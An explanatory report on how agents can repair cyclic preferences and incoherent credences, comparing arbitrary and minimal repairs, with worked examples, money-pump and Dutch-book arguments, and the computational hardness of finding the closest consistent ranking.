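# Minimal versus arbitrary repair of incoherent preferences and beliefs

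## What are incoherent preferences and beliefs, and what counts as a repair?

An agent, which might be a person, a committee or a computer program, has incoherent preferences when no single ranking of the options fits all of them. Its beliefs are incoherent when no single assignment of probabilities could have produced them. The agent can become coherent with almost no work if it does not care which ranking or simple set of probabilities it adopts, but it may then end up with values or beliefs that nothing in its earlier outlook supports. Finding the coherent attitudes that differ least from its existing ones is in general computationally hard, in the technical sense used in computer science.

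The problem arises in several settings. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, mention forecasters who want to merge conflicting predictions from several experts, market makers who must quote prices that nobody can exploit, and people who learn that their own beliefs conflict and want to move to the "closest" set that does not. Language models have the problem too, since small changes in the wording of a question can change the opinions they express.

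### Preferences that fit no ranking

A pairwise preference ranks one option above another. A cycle is a chain of these preferences that leads back to its starting point, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A total order ranks all the options from highest to lowest, without ties. No total order can fit a cycle, because the agent prefers some other option in the cycle to whichever one is ranked highest.

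Cyclic preferences can arise without carelessness. The book *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two lumps and three. When the taste is the same, the drinker prefers less sugar, and so prefers one lump to two and two to three. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and has a sweet tooth, and so prefers three to one. These preferences form a cycle, even though each is reasonable enough on its own.

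The standard objection to such preferences is the money pump, a series of trades in which the agent pays for something it could have kept for free. Suppose the drinker has a cup with one lump, trades it for a cup with three, and then trades that for a cup with two. The trader now offers the original cup in exchange for the two-lump cup and a penny. If the drinker's preference for one lump over two is worth at least a penny, the drinker accepts and ends up with the original cup and a penny less.

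A drinker who knows all the offers in advance can escape this version. They foresee that the last trade would cost a penny, so they stop after the first and keep the three lumps. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore gives a version that works on people who look ahead. The trader first offers to end the trading at once, for a penny, with the drinker keeping the one-lump cup. If the drinker refuses, the trader will offer two lumps, and if they refuse again, three. The drinker reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would take three lumps over one. Refusing the second offer therefore means ending up with three lumps, and since the drinker prefers two to three, they would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer therefore means ending up with two lumps. The drinker would rather have one lump and be a penny poorer, so they pay at the outset to keep a cup that they could have lost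 only through their own later choices.

Whether arguments like this give an agent a reason to change its preferences is disputed, but they do not determine which preferences it should change. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay for the website Arbital, applies the simple pump to three pizza toppings and points out that three options have six possible rankings (more, if the agent may be indifferent between some of them). Any of the six would stop the losses.

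A larger example will be useful from here on. An agent has five options, A to E, and a preference between every two of them, which makes ten preferences:

| Option | The agent prefers it to |
|---|---|
| A | B, C, D |
| B | C, D, E |
| C | D, E |
| D | E |
| E | A |

These preferences are incoherent because they contain cycles. The agent prefers A to B, B to E and E to A, and there are six other cycles, the longest of which runs through all five options. Preferences chosen at random are usually incoherent. Each of the ten preferences can point either way, which gives 1,024 possible patterns, and only 120 of those fit a ranking, one for each possible order of the five options.

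### Credences that fit no probability measure

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. A credence of 0.8 in rain means the agent thinks rain is 80% likely. To define when several credences fit together, we need possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might be, as far as the claims in question go. The claims "it will rain" and "it will be warm" give four possible worlds: warm and rainy, cold and rainy, warm and dry, and cold and dry. A probability measure gives each world a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of a claim is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true.

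On the definition Hess and Levine use, an agent's credences are coherent when at least one probability measure gives every claim on the agent's list exactly the credence the agent gives it. The agent need not have any measure in mind, and often many measures meet this condition.

The counterpart of the money pump is the Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair by the agent's own credences but together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to its article on Bayesian epistemology, gives the smallest example. An agent has credence 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation. By those credences, 51 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true, and also for one that pays a dollar if it is false. The agent buys both for $1.02. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the agent is certain to lose two cents.

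The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general result as a theorem and its converse. If an agent's betting prices break the rules of probability, there is a set of bets at those prices that guarantees a loss to one side. If the prices obey the rules, there is no such set, given suitable limits on which bets count. The article notes that the loss is certain only if somebody offers the bets and the agent takes them, and an agent can always decline. Bruno de Finetti, who introduced the words "coherent" and "incoherent" in this sense, identified credences with betting prices. This report uses "credence" to mean a degree of belief, whether or not anyone is taking bets.

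The second running example has two events, R and W, say rain and warmth. The agent gives credence 0.3 to R, 0.8 to W and 0.5 to "R and W". These credences are incoherent because a conjunction cannot be more likely than one of its parts. Whenever it is both rainy and warm, it is rainy. Hess and Levine state that the probability of rain must equal that of warm rain plus that of cold rain. With 0.3 for rain and 0.5 for warm rain, cold rain would need a probability of minus 0.2.

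A bookmaker can exploit this error for a guaranteed profit. The agent will pay 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if R and W both happen, and will sell for 30 cents a ticket worth a dollar if R happens. After both trades, the agent is down 20 cents. If it is rainy and warm, the two payouts cancel, and if it is dry, neither ticket pays, so the loss stays at 20 cents. If it is rainy and cold, the agent must also pay out a dollar, for a total loss of $1.20. The conflict is between the agent's credence of 0.3 in R and its credence of 0.5 in both R and W. The credence in W is consistent with either of these, and the bets don't depend on it.

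### Repairs, and how to measure them

A repair replaces incoherent preferences with a total order, or incoherent beliefs with a set of coherent credences. In an arbitrary repair, the agent chooses its new preferences or beliefs without regard to its old ones, for instance by ranking its options alphabetically. A minimal repair is a coherent set of preferences or beliefs at the smallest possible distance from the original set.

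The basic measure of distance between a set of preferences and a ranking is the number of flips, where a flip is one pairwise preference that the repair reverses. For the coffee drinker, three of the six possible rankings of one, two and three lumps reverse one preference, and the other three reverse two. The three one-flip rankings are therefore all minimal repairs, and the drinker can't choose among them by counting flips. A drinker who simply ranks the cups from most sugar to least has made an arbitrary repair, which in this case takes two flips.

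Credences can move by a little or a lot, so counting the ones that changed would throw away most of the information. The usual remedy is to take the change in each credence, square it, and add up the squares. If the original credences are q₁, q₂ and so on up to qₙ, and the repaired ones are p₁ to pₙ, the distance is

(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + … + (pₙ − qₙ)².

Suppose an agent has credence 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation. The minimal repair lowers both to 0.5, a squared distance of 0.01² + 0.01², or 0.0002. The agent could also reach coherence by becoming certain of the claim, with credences of 1 and 0, but the squared distance would then be 0.49² + 0.51², or 0.5002, about 2,500 times as great. Either repair protects the agent from a Dutch book, so coherence alone does not distinguish someone who is evenly undecided from someone who has become certain for no reason.

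Because changes are squared, two changes of 0.1 add up to 0.02, while a single change of 0.2 counts as 0.04. A correction spread over several credences therefore counts as smaller than the same total correction made to one. Hess and Levine also study a measure from information theory, the binary Kullback–Leibler divergence, which counts the same absolute change more heavily when the credence is close to 0 or 1. A repair that is minimal by one measure need not be minimal by another, so a claim that a repair is "minimal" is incomplete without the measure.

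The closest repair may not be the right one. A faithful repair keeps what the agent itself considers important in its original attitudes. An agent might care a great deal about one of its preferences and hardly at all about three others, but a count of flips treats all four alike. The definitions do not determine how often minimal repairs are faithful.

Unfaithful repairs are a concern because they can cause value drift, a change in an agent's values that its earlier values gave it no reason to make. Many changes are not drift. Suppose the coffee drinker avoided a third lump only to limit sugar, then learns that the third lump is a sugar-free sweetener and stops minding it. The new preference follows from the old concern and a new fact. Drift does occur if the drinker instead repairs the preferences by ranking the cups from most sugar to least, because that ranking came to mind first. The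 drinker now prefers three lumps to two and would pay for the exchange, despite having had no reason to want it before the repair.

### What it means for a repair to be hard

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the time needed to solve it grows with the problem's size. A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. With thirty options, a method whose number of steps is the cube of the number of options takes 27,000 steps, which a computer can do almost instantly. Thirty options have more than 10³² possible rankings, too many for any computer to check one by one.

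Many problems have answers that are easy to check but seem hard to find. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of a Sudoku, which can take a long time to fill in but only seconds to check. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and finding one would also yield one for every easily checked problem. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, includes among the easily checked problems finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another and finding the shortest tour through a list of cities.

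The claim that no such method exists is a conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, which was still unproved in early December 2026. Most computer scientists believe it, and Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put its probability at 96%. In October 2026, OpenAI disproved a stronger conjecture, the exponential-time hypothesis. It held that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The disproof doesn't change what NP-hardness means, because the new algorithm still takes more than polynomial time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) explains that the algorithm also gives nothing new for problems such as finding the shortest tour.

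NP-hardness concerns the worst case as problems grow. If P ≠ NP, no method is both always right and always fast on every instance of an NP-hard problem, but some methods may still be fast on most instances that arise in practice. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the record-breaking algorithm will never beat conflict-driven clause learning, the main technique in practical logic solvers, even though that technique has no comparable guarantee. Small instances are also manageable. The five-option example has 120 rankings, which a patient person could check in an afternoon.

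## Why is coherence cheap when nothing has to be kept?

Coherence depends on how an agent's attitudes fit together, regardless of what they were before. An agent that wants only coherence can therefore ignore its old preferences or credences, and becoming coherent is harder only when it wants to keep some of them.

### Writing down any ranking

An agent can repair its preferences this way by listing its options in any order and preferring whichever comes earlier on the list. The new preferences can't form a cycle, because each option in the cycle would have to come before the next and the last before the first, which would put the first option before itself.

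Suppose the agent with five options writes E, D, C, B, A. This ranking keeps only one of its ten original preferences, E over A, and flips the other nine. Alphabetical order would have kept nine and flipped one. Either list takes five steps to write and protects the agent from money pumps.

The method is fast because the agent never consults the preferences it is replacing. With thirty options, it lists thirty names and ignores 435 pairwise preferences. Finding the ranking that reverses the fewest of those preferences requires taking them into account, and is NP-hard in general.

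### Becoming certain of everything

An agent can make its credences coherent by picking one possible world and becoming certain that it is the actual one. It chooses "true" or "false" for each basic claim, such as R and W, and works out each compound claim from its parts. It then gives true claims a credence of 1 and false claims a credence of 0. These credences are coherent because assigning a weight of 1 to one world and 0 to every other world defines a probability measure. The procedure takes time roughly proportional to the total length of the claims.

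In the two-event example, the agent starts with credences of 0.3 in R, 0.8 in W and 0.5 in "R and W". If it makes both events true, its credences become 1, 1 and 1, at a squared distance of 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.5², or 0.78. It could just as easily have picked any of the other worlds:

| World | R | W | R and W | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and rainy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Cold and rainy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.38 |
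| Warm and dry | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Cold and dry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |

All four leave the agent certain about the weather, and that certainty would be hard to undo. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising credences given evidence, never changes a credence of 0 or 1.

### Spreading belief evenly

A less dogmatic agent might adopt the uniform measure, which gives every world the same weight. Two basic claims make four worlds, so each world gets a weight of 1/4. R and W then each get a credence of 0.5, and "R and W" gets 0.25. The squared distance from the original credences is about 0.19, half the squared distance to the nearest single world.

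The uniform measure is easy to describe but can be very hard to use. With n basic claims there are 2ⁿ worlds, and the probability of a compound claim is the number of worlds in which it is true, divided by 2ⁿ. For example, with three basic claims x, y and z, the compound claim "(x or y) and (y or z)" is true in all four worlds where y is true and in the one world where y is false but x and z are true, so its probability is 5/8. For a long claim about hundreds of basic claims, there may be no such shortcut for counting the worlds.

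Computer scientists call this task model counting. It is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp-P-hard"), meaning it is at least as hard as any problem of counting solutions that are each easy to check. *Approximate Model Counting* (2023) credits this result to Leslie Valiant. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, because anyone who knows the number knows whether it is zero.

Counting the worlds that satisfy a claim can be much harder than finding one. Consider claims built like the example above, from pairs joined by "or", with no negations. An agent that believes in a single world can satisfy any such claim by making every basic claim true. But *Backdoors to Satisfaction* (2011), a survey of methods for logic problems, reports that counting the worlds is #P-hard even for claims of this kind. Estimating the count to within a factor of 2 to the power n^(1−ε) is still NP-hard,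 for any ε above zero. *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* likewise finds that estimating the probability of a logical formula is intractable in surprisingly restricted cases.

An agent can be both coherent and moderate without doing this counting. It could draw 100 worlds at random, give each draw a weight of 0.01, and evaluate every claim in all of them. The resulting credences are exactly coherent because the weighted draws form a probability measure, and the work is only 100 times that for one world. For any given claim, the credence will usually be within ten percentage points of the one it would get if all worlds were weighted equally. But a claim that is true in only one world out of a billion will almost certainly get a credence of 0. The hardness results for estimates still apply because they concern estimates that must get the proportion right even for claims that rare.

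### When some beliefs must stay certain

The easy methods for credences assume that the agent is willing to give up any of them. If it insists on keeping a credence of 1 in certain claims, perhaps because they are laws of physics or the rules of a game, it must put all its weight on worlds where all those claims are true, and there may be no such world. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023), which studies a way of representing probabilistic information that may conflict, uses this fact in a proof, where a probability measure confined to the worlds that make a formula true exists only if the formula is satisfiable, meaning that there is at least one such world.

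Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is NP-hard, so finding a permitted world can be hard even when one exists. Once the agent finds one, it can complete the repair by putting all its credence in that world. The difficulty doesn't depend on distance, so the search can be hard even if the agent is willing to change every other credence by any amount.

### When some preferences must stay

Preferences are easier to check for coherence. An agent can quickly find out whether a set of pairwise preferences fits some ranking, because only a cycle can prevent it. If there is no cycle, a topological sort extends the set to a total order.

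Suppose the five-option agent insists on keeping four of its preferences: E over A, A over B, A over C, and C over D. It has no objection to losing the other six. For each option, it counts how many of the four preferences rank something above that option. It places an option with a count of zero at the top of the ranking, crosses out the preferences that start from that option, and lowers the counts accordingly. Then it repeats the process with what remains:

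| Step | Options with nothing left above them | Option placed next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | E |
| 2 | A | A |
| 3 | B and C | B |
| 4 | C | C |
| 5 | D | D |

The resulting order is E, A, B, C, D. The agent keeps the four preferences it insisted on and happens to keep three of the others, so it flips three. At step 3 it had a free choice. If it had placed C, then D, then B, it would still have kept the required four but flipped five preferences instead of three.

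The method gets stuck only if every remaining option has another remaining option above it. The agent could then keep moving up from option to option and, since there are finitely many, would eventually return to one it had already visited. The preferences to be kept would therefore contain a cycle, and no ranking could keep them all. Because the agent places each option once and crosses out each preference once, the running time grows linearly with the number of options plus the number of preferences to be kept.

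Topological sort therefore solves the problem for an agent that already knows which preferences matter to it, but it doesn't help the agent choose which to give up when it can't keep them all.

### Keeping the behaviour and redescribing the options

An agent can also easily become coherent by keeping all its choices and changing how it describes the options.

*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But when the choice is between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle if "home" is one option, but not if it is split into two: staying at home without being a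 coward, which Maurice ranks first, and staying at home as a coward, which he ranks last.

The trouble is that the same move works for any preferences. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can count "A when offered against B" and "A when offered against C" as separate outcomes. It can then rank "A when offered against B" first, followed by B, C and "A when offered against C". This removes the cycle without changing what the agent chooses. For the five-option agent, splitting every option by its rival gives twenty outcomes, each of which appears in only one choice. The ten preferences become ten separate pairs, which can't form a cycle, so a topological sort can turn them into a ranking without reversing any of them.

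Filipović's second case is an investor, Herb, who cares only about returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. The only reason is that Herb dislikes certain options when they are paired with certain others. If Herb may redescribe the shares as freely as Maurice redescribes home, the rule against cycles does not rule out any set of preferences.

Philosophers have proposed several limits on redescription. Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. *Money-Pump Arguments* adopts a similar principle and argues that a cup bought for a penny is the same outcome whether or not the drinker could have kept it for free. James Dreier's test also covers preferences between options the agent could never actually choose between. The coffee drinker who redescribes the cups prefers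 "one lump when offered against two" to two lumps, and two lumps to three, so to be coherent must also prefer that one-lump cup to three lumps. No real choice can test this, since offering three lumps would change the description. But the drinker can imagine the choice, and someone with a sweet tooth would presumably still want three lumps, because the one-lump cup tastes the same whatever it was offered against. The drinker's preferences would therefore still be incoherent on Dreier's test.

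Filipović argues that no such limit succeeds. Herb might pass Dreier's test, since someone so attached to particular match-ups could easily have the imaginary preferences to go with them. More generally, if the agent's own concerns decide which differences count, almost any cycle can be explained away. If something else decides, somebody has to say which concerns are reasonable, and consistency alone can't settle that. Filipović suggests giving up fine redescription and accepting that the rule against cycles holds only in some areas of choice.

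### Is all behaviour coherent?

A broader version of the same argument matters in debates about advanced AI. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent maximises expected utility if it always chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average. Some writers have argued that capable AI systems will tend towards coherence, will therefore maximise expected utility, and will therefore pursue goals single-mindedly. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function.

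Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes the objection that any behavior can count as coherent, and then argues against it. For example, a creature that only twitches on the ground perfectly maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the creature in fact does, given the whole history of the world up to that point, and 0 to anything else. Even an apparent money pump need not be incoherent. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home ends up in the same place with less money, but wanted to spend time in Paris.

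One reply is that redescription doesn't reduce the agent's losses. If the coffee drinker relabels the cups but trades as before, the trader still collects the penny. *One path to coherence*, a post about how incoherent agents might resolve their preferences, calls redescription conditionalization, because the agent's preferences come to depend on its situation. The post suggests that this could be the simplest route to coherence for a model trained to predict text, since the model's outputs already depend on its inputs. But it accepts that an agent losing resources because of a preference cycle will go on losing them.

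Whether that penny counts as a loss depends on what the agent wants. The traveller, for example, got something for the airfare. Filipović similarly argues that money pumps count against a redescription only if outcomes should be described as goods that people can exchange. So the reply works for an agent that cares about money or other resources and gets nothing it values in return, but not for one that really cares about the history of its trades.

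Grace gives an example where the loss is real. A software assistant agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes. If the assistant prefers having a gym membership, a better membership, and more money, but weighs these inconsistently from one choice to the next, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. This is so even though some utility function ranks that sequence of purchases above all others.

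Coherence also rules out a good deal once it is settled what the utility function may depend on. *A simple toy coherence theorem* considers an agent that moves deterministically between states and cares only about the state it ends up in. Suppose it could move from any state to any other at every step, but always stays where it is. Staying at A when it could have reached B is optimal only if A is at least as good as B, and staying at B requires the reverse. The same holds for every pair, so the behaviour is optimal only if the agent values all final states equally. If the agent may also value what happens along the way, any behaviour is optimal for some set of values.

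A utility function fitted after the event also can't be used to predict anything, as *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* points out. To predict the twitching creature's behavior, a programmer could write a program that prints "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the whole world and then searched for the action with the highest score would be much longer and no more accurate. A chess program's moves, however, are usually easier to predict by asking which move would help it win than by working through its code by hand.

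## How hard is it to find the closest consistent ranking, and how near can a fast method get?

Once an agent with cyclic preferences knows which preferences to give up, topological sort can quickly turn the remaining ones into a ranking. A minimal repair gives up as few preferences as possible. Finding that smallest set is NP-hard, although a computer can still do it exactly for about thirty options. Beyond that, the agent needs a faster method, and the methods differ in how many of the original preferences they keep.

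### Flips and feedback arc sets

Each option can be drawn as a point, and each preference as an arrow, called an arc, from the option the agent prefers to the other one. A cycle of preferences is then a loop of arcs. A feedback arc set contains at least one arc from every loop, so removing the set leaves no loops. The smallest feedback arc set has exactly as many arcs as a minimal repair has flips, so Borsik and Madarasi (2025), in *Vertex-ordering and arc-partitioning problems*, treat finding one as equivalent to finding the other.

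The minimum number of flips equals the size of the smallest feedback arc set. If we remove every preference that a ranking flips, the remaining arcs all point down the ranking, so they can't form a loop. The flipped preferences are therefore a feedback arc set, and the smallest such set can't be larger than the minimum number of flips. Conversely, if we remove any feedback arc set, topological sort gives a ranking that keeps every remaining preference. That ranking can flip only preferences in the set, so the minimum number of flips can't be larger than the smallest feedback arc set.

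In the five-option example, the agent prefers earlier letters to later ones in every case except E over A. Without that preference there is no cycle, so all seven cycles include it. No other preference is in all seven, because the cycle through A, B and E and the cycle through A, C and E share only "E over A". The only minimal repair is therefore to flip "E over A", which gives the ranking A, B, C, D, E. But the coffee drinker had three minimal repairs.

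### Why the problem is NP-hard

Computer scientists usually prove that a problem is NP-hard by a reduction, which translates every instance of a known hard problem into an instance of the new one, so that a fast method for the new problem would also solve the old one. Richard Karp used reductions in 1972 to show that 21 problems are NP-hard, including vertex cover and feedback arc set. The reduction from vertex cover to feedback arc set is short enough to give in full.

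A guard at a junction in a museum can watch every corridor that meets there. A vertex cover is a set of junctions where guards would together watch every corridor, and the problem is to find the smallest such set. If corridors connect each pair of three junctions x, y and z, one guard leaves the opposite corridor unwatched, so it takes two guards to watch all three.

To turn a museum into a set of preferences, split each junction into two options, an "in" and an "out", and let the agent prefer the in-option to the out-option. Then add two preferences for each corridor, one in each direction, from the out-option at one end to the in-option at the other. The triangle gives six options and nine preferences:

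| Part of the museum | Preferences |
|---|---|
| Junction x | x-in over x-out |
| Junction y | y-in over y-out |
| Junction z | z-in over z-out |
| Corridor between x and y | x-out over y-in, y-out over x-in |
| Corridor between y and z | y-out over z-in, z-out over y-in |
| Corridor between x and z | x-out over z-in, z-out over x-in |

Every corridor now has its own loop. The loop for the corridor between x and y runs from x-in to x-out, then to y-in, y-out and back to x-in.

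Any set of guards that watches every corridor gives a feedback arc set of the same size, made up of each guarded junction's preference for its in-option over its out-option. A loop can pass through a junction only by going from "in" to "out", and must then follow a corridor to a neighbouring junction and cross that one too. At least one of these two junctions has a guard, so removing its preference breaks the loop.

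Conversely, any set of removed preferences that breaks every loop gives a set of guards that is no larger. If the removed set includes a corridor preference such as "x-out over y-in", the agent can put it back and remove "y-in over y-out" instead. Every loop stays broken, because the only arc leaving y-in goes to y-out, so any loop through y-in must use it. After all such swaps, the set is no larger than before and contains only junction preferences. Guards at those junctions watch every corridor, since a corridor with no guard at either end would still have a loop.

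The smallest number of guards therefore equals the smallest number of removals, and in the triangle both are two. Removing "x-in over x-out" and "y-in over y-out" leaves preferences that fit the ranking x-out, y-out, z-in, z-out, x-in, y-in. One removal would not be enough, because no preference lies on all three corridor loops.

This construction leaves some pairs of options uncompared, six out of fifteen in the triangle. But finding a minimal repair is still NP-hard when an agent compares every pair. Noga Alon proved this in 2006, and Pierre Charbit, Stéphan Thomassé and Anders Yeo proved it independently.

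### Combining several rankings

When an agent has compared every pair of options, a ranking that flips the fewest of those comparisons is called a Slater ranking, after Patrick Slater, who proposed it in 1961. A closely related problem is how to combine an agent's several rankings, each coherent on its own, into one.

Suppose someone is choosing between three flats, X, Y and Z. They rank the flats X, Y, Z by rent; Y, Z, X by size; and Z, X, Y by commute. Two of the three criteria put X above Y, two put Y above Z, and two put Z above X. If the person follows the majority of criteria on each pair, their preferences form a cycle.

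A Kemeny ranking minimises the total distance to the original rankings, where the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they put in opposite orders. The ranking X, Y, Z matches the ranking by rent and differs on two pairs from each of the rankings by size and by commute, for a total of four. Those two rankings also score four, and the other three possible rankings score five. If each criterion's verdict on each pair counts as a vote, Kemeny's method removes the fewest votes needed for the rest not to conflict, as Atkinson, Ganz and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Strong Maximum Circulation Algorithm*. A Slater ranking counts majorities instead, so it treats a two-to-one majority and a unanimous one alike.

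John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed in 1989 that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. Kawashima and Sukegawa (2026), in *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties*, note that this holds even with only four rankings to combine. Someone who ranks a long list of flats by each of four clear criteria may therefore have no quick way to find the best compromise between the four rankings.

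### Exact answers without checking every ranking

An agent can find a minimal repair without examining every possible ranking. Suppose it has decided which options will fill the top places but not their order. An option placed further down causes a flip whenever the agent prefers it to something above it. The number of those flips depends only on which options are above it, not on their order. So for each group of top options, the agent needs to remember only the order with the fewest flips.

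The method starts with the smallest groups and works up. For each group, it tries every member in last place. The cost is the fewest flips for the rest of the group, which the agent has already worked out, plus the number of those options to which it prefers the one in last place. Here is the final step for the five-option example:

| Option in last place | Fewest flips among the other four | Extra flips from placing it last | Total |
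|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent puts E last, for a total of one flip. It then looks up the best order it found for A, B, C and D, which is alphabetical and requires no flips.

With n options there are 2ⁿ groups, counting the empty one, and n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to extend a group by one option. Checking every ranking would take n! ("n factorial") steps, the product of all the whole numbers up to n. With twenty options there are 1,048,576 groups but about 2.4 billion billion rankings. The gap widens quickly:

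| Options | Possible rankings | Ways to extend a group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 80 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 5,120 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | about 10 million |
| 30 | 2.7 × 10³² | about 16 billion |
| 35 | 1.0 × 10⁴⁰ | about 600 billion |

Each extension also requires counting some preferences, so the running time is 2ⁿ times a small power of n. This is still exponential, and each additional option slightly more than doubles the running time. The method also has to store a result for every group, so memory can become the limit before running time does.

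*Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026) uses the same structure to test whether observed choices could have come from a population in which everyone has a strict ranking. Part of the test is a repeated search for the ranking with the best score. Each search finds the shortest path from the empty set of options to the full set, adding one option at each step. The program handles up to 35 options on a desktop computer with 32 gigabytes of graphics memory. On a dataset with 25 options, the paper's methods cut the time for the whole statistical test from 57 hours to about 25 minutes.

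It is now less clear whether exact methods must take exponential time. For many NP-hard problems, the argument that they must rested on the exponential-time hypothesis (ETH), which OpenAI disproved in October 2026. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Anthropic posted a disproof at about the same time and that a simpler one followed within a month. These results remove the basis for that argument, but OpenAI's algorithm gives no practical speed-up. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

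### Keeping at least half

For hundreds of options, the agent needs a method that runs in polynomial time, even if the result isn't always minimal. The simplest method with any guarantee starts with an arbitrary ranking, counts how many preferences it keeps, and reverses it if the count is less than half. Every preference agrees with either the ranking or its reverse, so one of the two keeps at least half. The arbitrary ranking E, D, C, B, A keeps only one of the five-option agent's ten preferences, and its reverse keeps the other nine. With thirty options and 435 preferences, the method keeps at least 218.

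A random ranking also keeps half of the preferences on average, since it has an even chance of putting any two options in the preferred order. In 2008 Venkatesan Guruswami and two co-authors showed that no fast method can guarantee to do appreciably better on every set of preferences, assuming P ≠ NP and the Unique Games Conjecture. Austrin, Manokaran and Wenner report in *On the NP-Hardness of Approximating Ordering Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2018) that the best known fast method improves on one half only by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the number of options grows.

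In a unique game, each variable takes a value from a fixed list, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. If all the constraints can hold together, a solution is easy to find by trying different values for one variable and following the constraints to work out the others, until there is no contradiction. But Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that, when the list of values is long enough, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which nearly all the constraints can hold together from games in which hardly any can.

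Experts disagreed for two decades about whether Khot's conjecture was true. Austrin and colleagues considered it open and noted that some newer algorithms had cast doubt on it, so they looked for results that didn't depend on it. They proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than about 14/15 of the largest number of preferences that any ranking could keep. That left a wide gap between 14/15 and the one half guaranteed by taking the better of an arbitrary ranking and its reverse.

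OpenAI closed the gap in October 2026 by publishing a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture found by one of its models. The proof comes with a certificate from the proof checker Lean (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). Three computer scientists who had heard rumours of the proof hurried to publish a milestone result of their own (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced to Beat*, 2026).

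The result of Guruswami and co-authors now depends only on P ≠ NP, which is still unproved. Topological sort finds a ranking that keeps every preference, if one exists, in time proportional to the size of the problem. But if the preferences are slightly incoherent, so that the best ranking keeps 99% of them, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to find one that keeps even 51%, assuming P ≠ NP.

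A ranking that keeps half of the preferences can require far more flips than necessary. If ten flips could repair an agent's 1,000 preferences, such a ranking would still flip 500. If P ≠ NP, the October proofs also rule out a much more useful guarantee, that a fast method never makes more than two or three times the fewest flips. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a proof that it is NP-hard to come within any fixed factor of the smallest directed feedback vertex set, which is the smallest set of points whose removal breaks every loop. The splitting trick from the museum example turns that problem into one about preferences. Once each point is split into an in-option and an out-option, removing the arc between them has the same effect as removing the point.

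These limits apply to the worst cases among agents that leave many pairs uncompared. Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy showed in 2007 that when an agent compares every pair, a polynomial-time method can come within any chosen percentage of the minimum number of flips.

### Avoiding needless flips

An agent can also find a repair in which every flip is needed. It removes one preference from a cycle and repeats this until no cycles remain. Then it goes back through the removed preferences and restores each one that no longer completes a cycle. Finally, it ranks the options by topological sort.

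Suppose the five-option agent first finds the cycle through A, B and E and removes "A over B". Next it finds the cycle through A, C and E and removes "E over A". No cycles remain. The agent then goes back to "A over B" and restores it, because doing so no longer creates a cycle. It can't restore "E over A", so it ends up removing only that preference, which is the minimal repair.

The method would have done less well with worse choices. Suppose it removes "A over B" from the first cycle, "A over C" from the second, and "A over D" from the cycle through A, D and E. Again no cycles remain, but this time it can't restore any of the three preferences, because B, C and D are all still above E, and E is above A, so putting any of them back would complete a cycle. The resulting ranking is B, C, D, E, A, with three flips.

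If the agent keeps its other preferences, undoing any one or two of those three flips would create a new cycle. To reach the minimal repair, it would have to undo all three and flip "E over A", which it had decided to keep. With thirty options, the same pattern can lead to 28 flips where one would have been enough.

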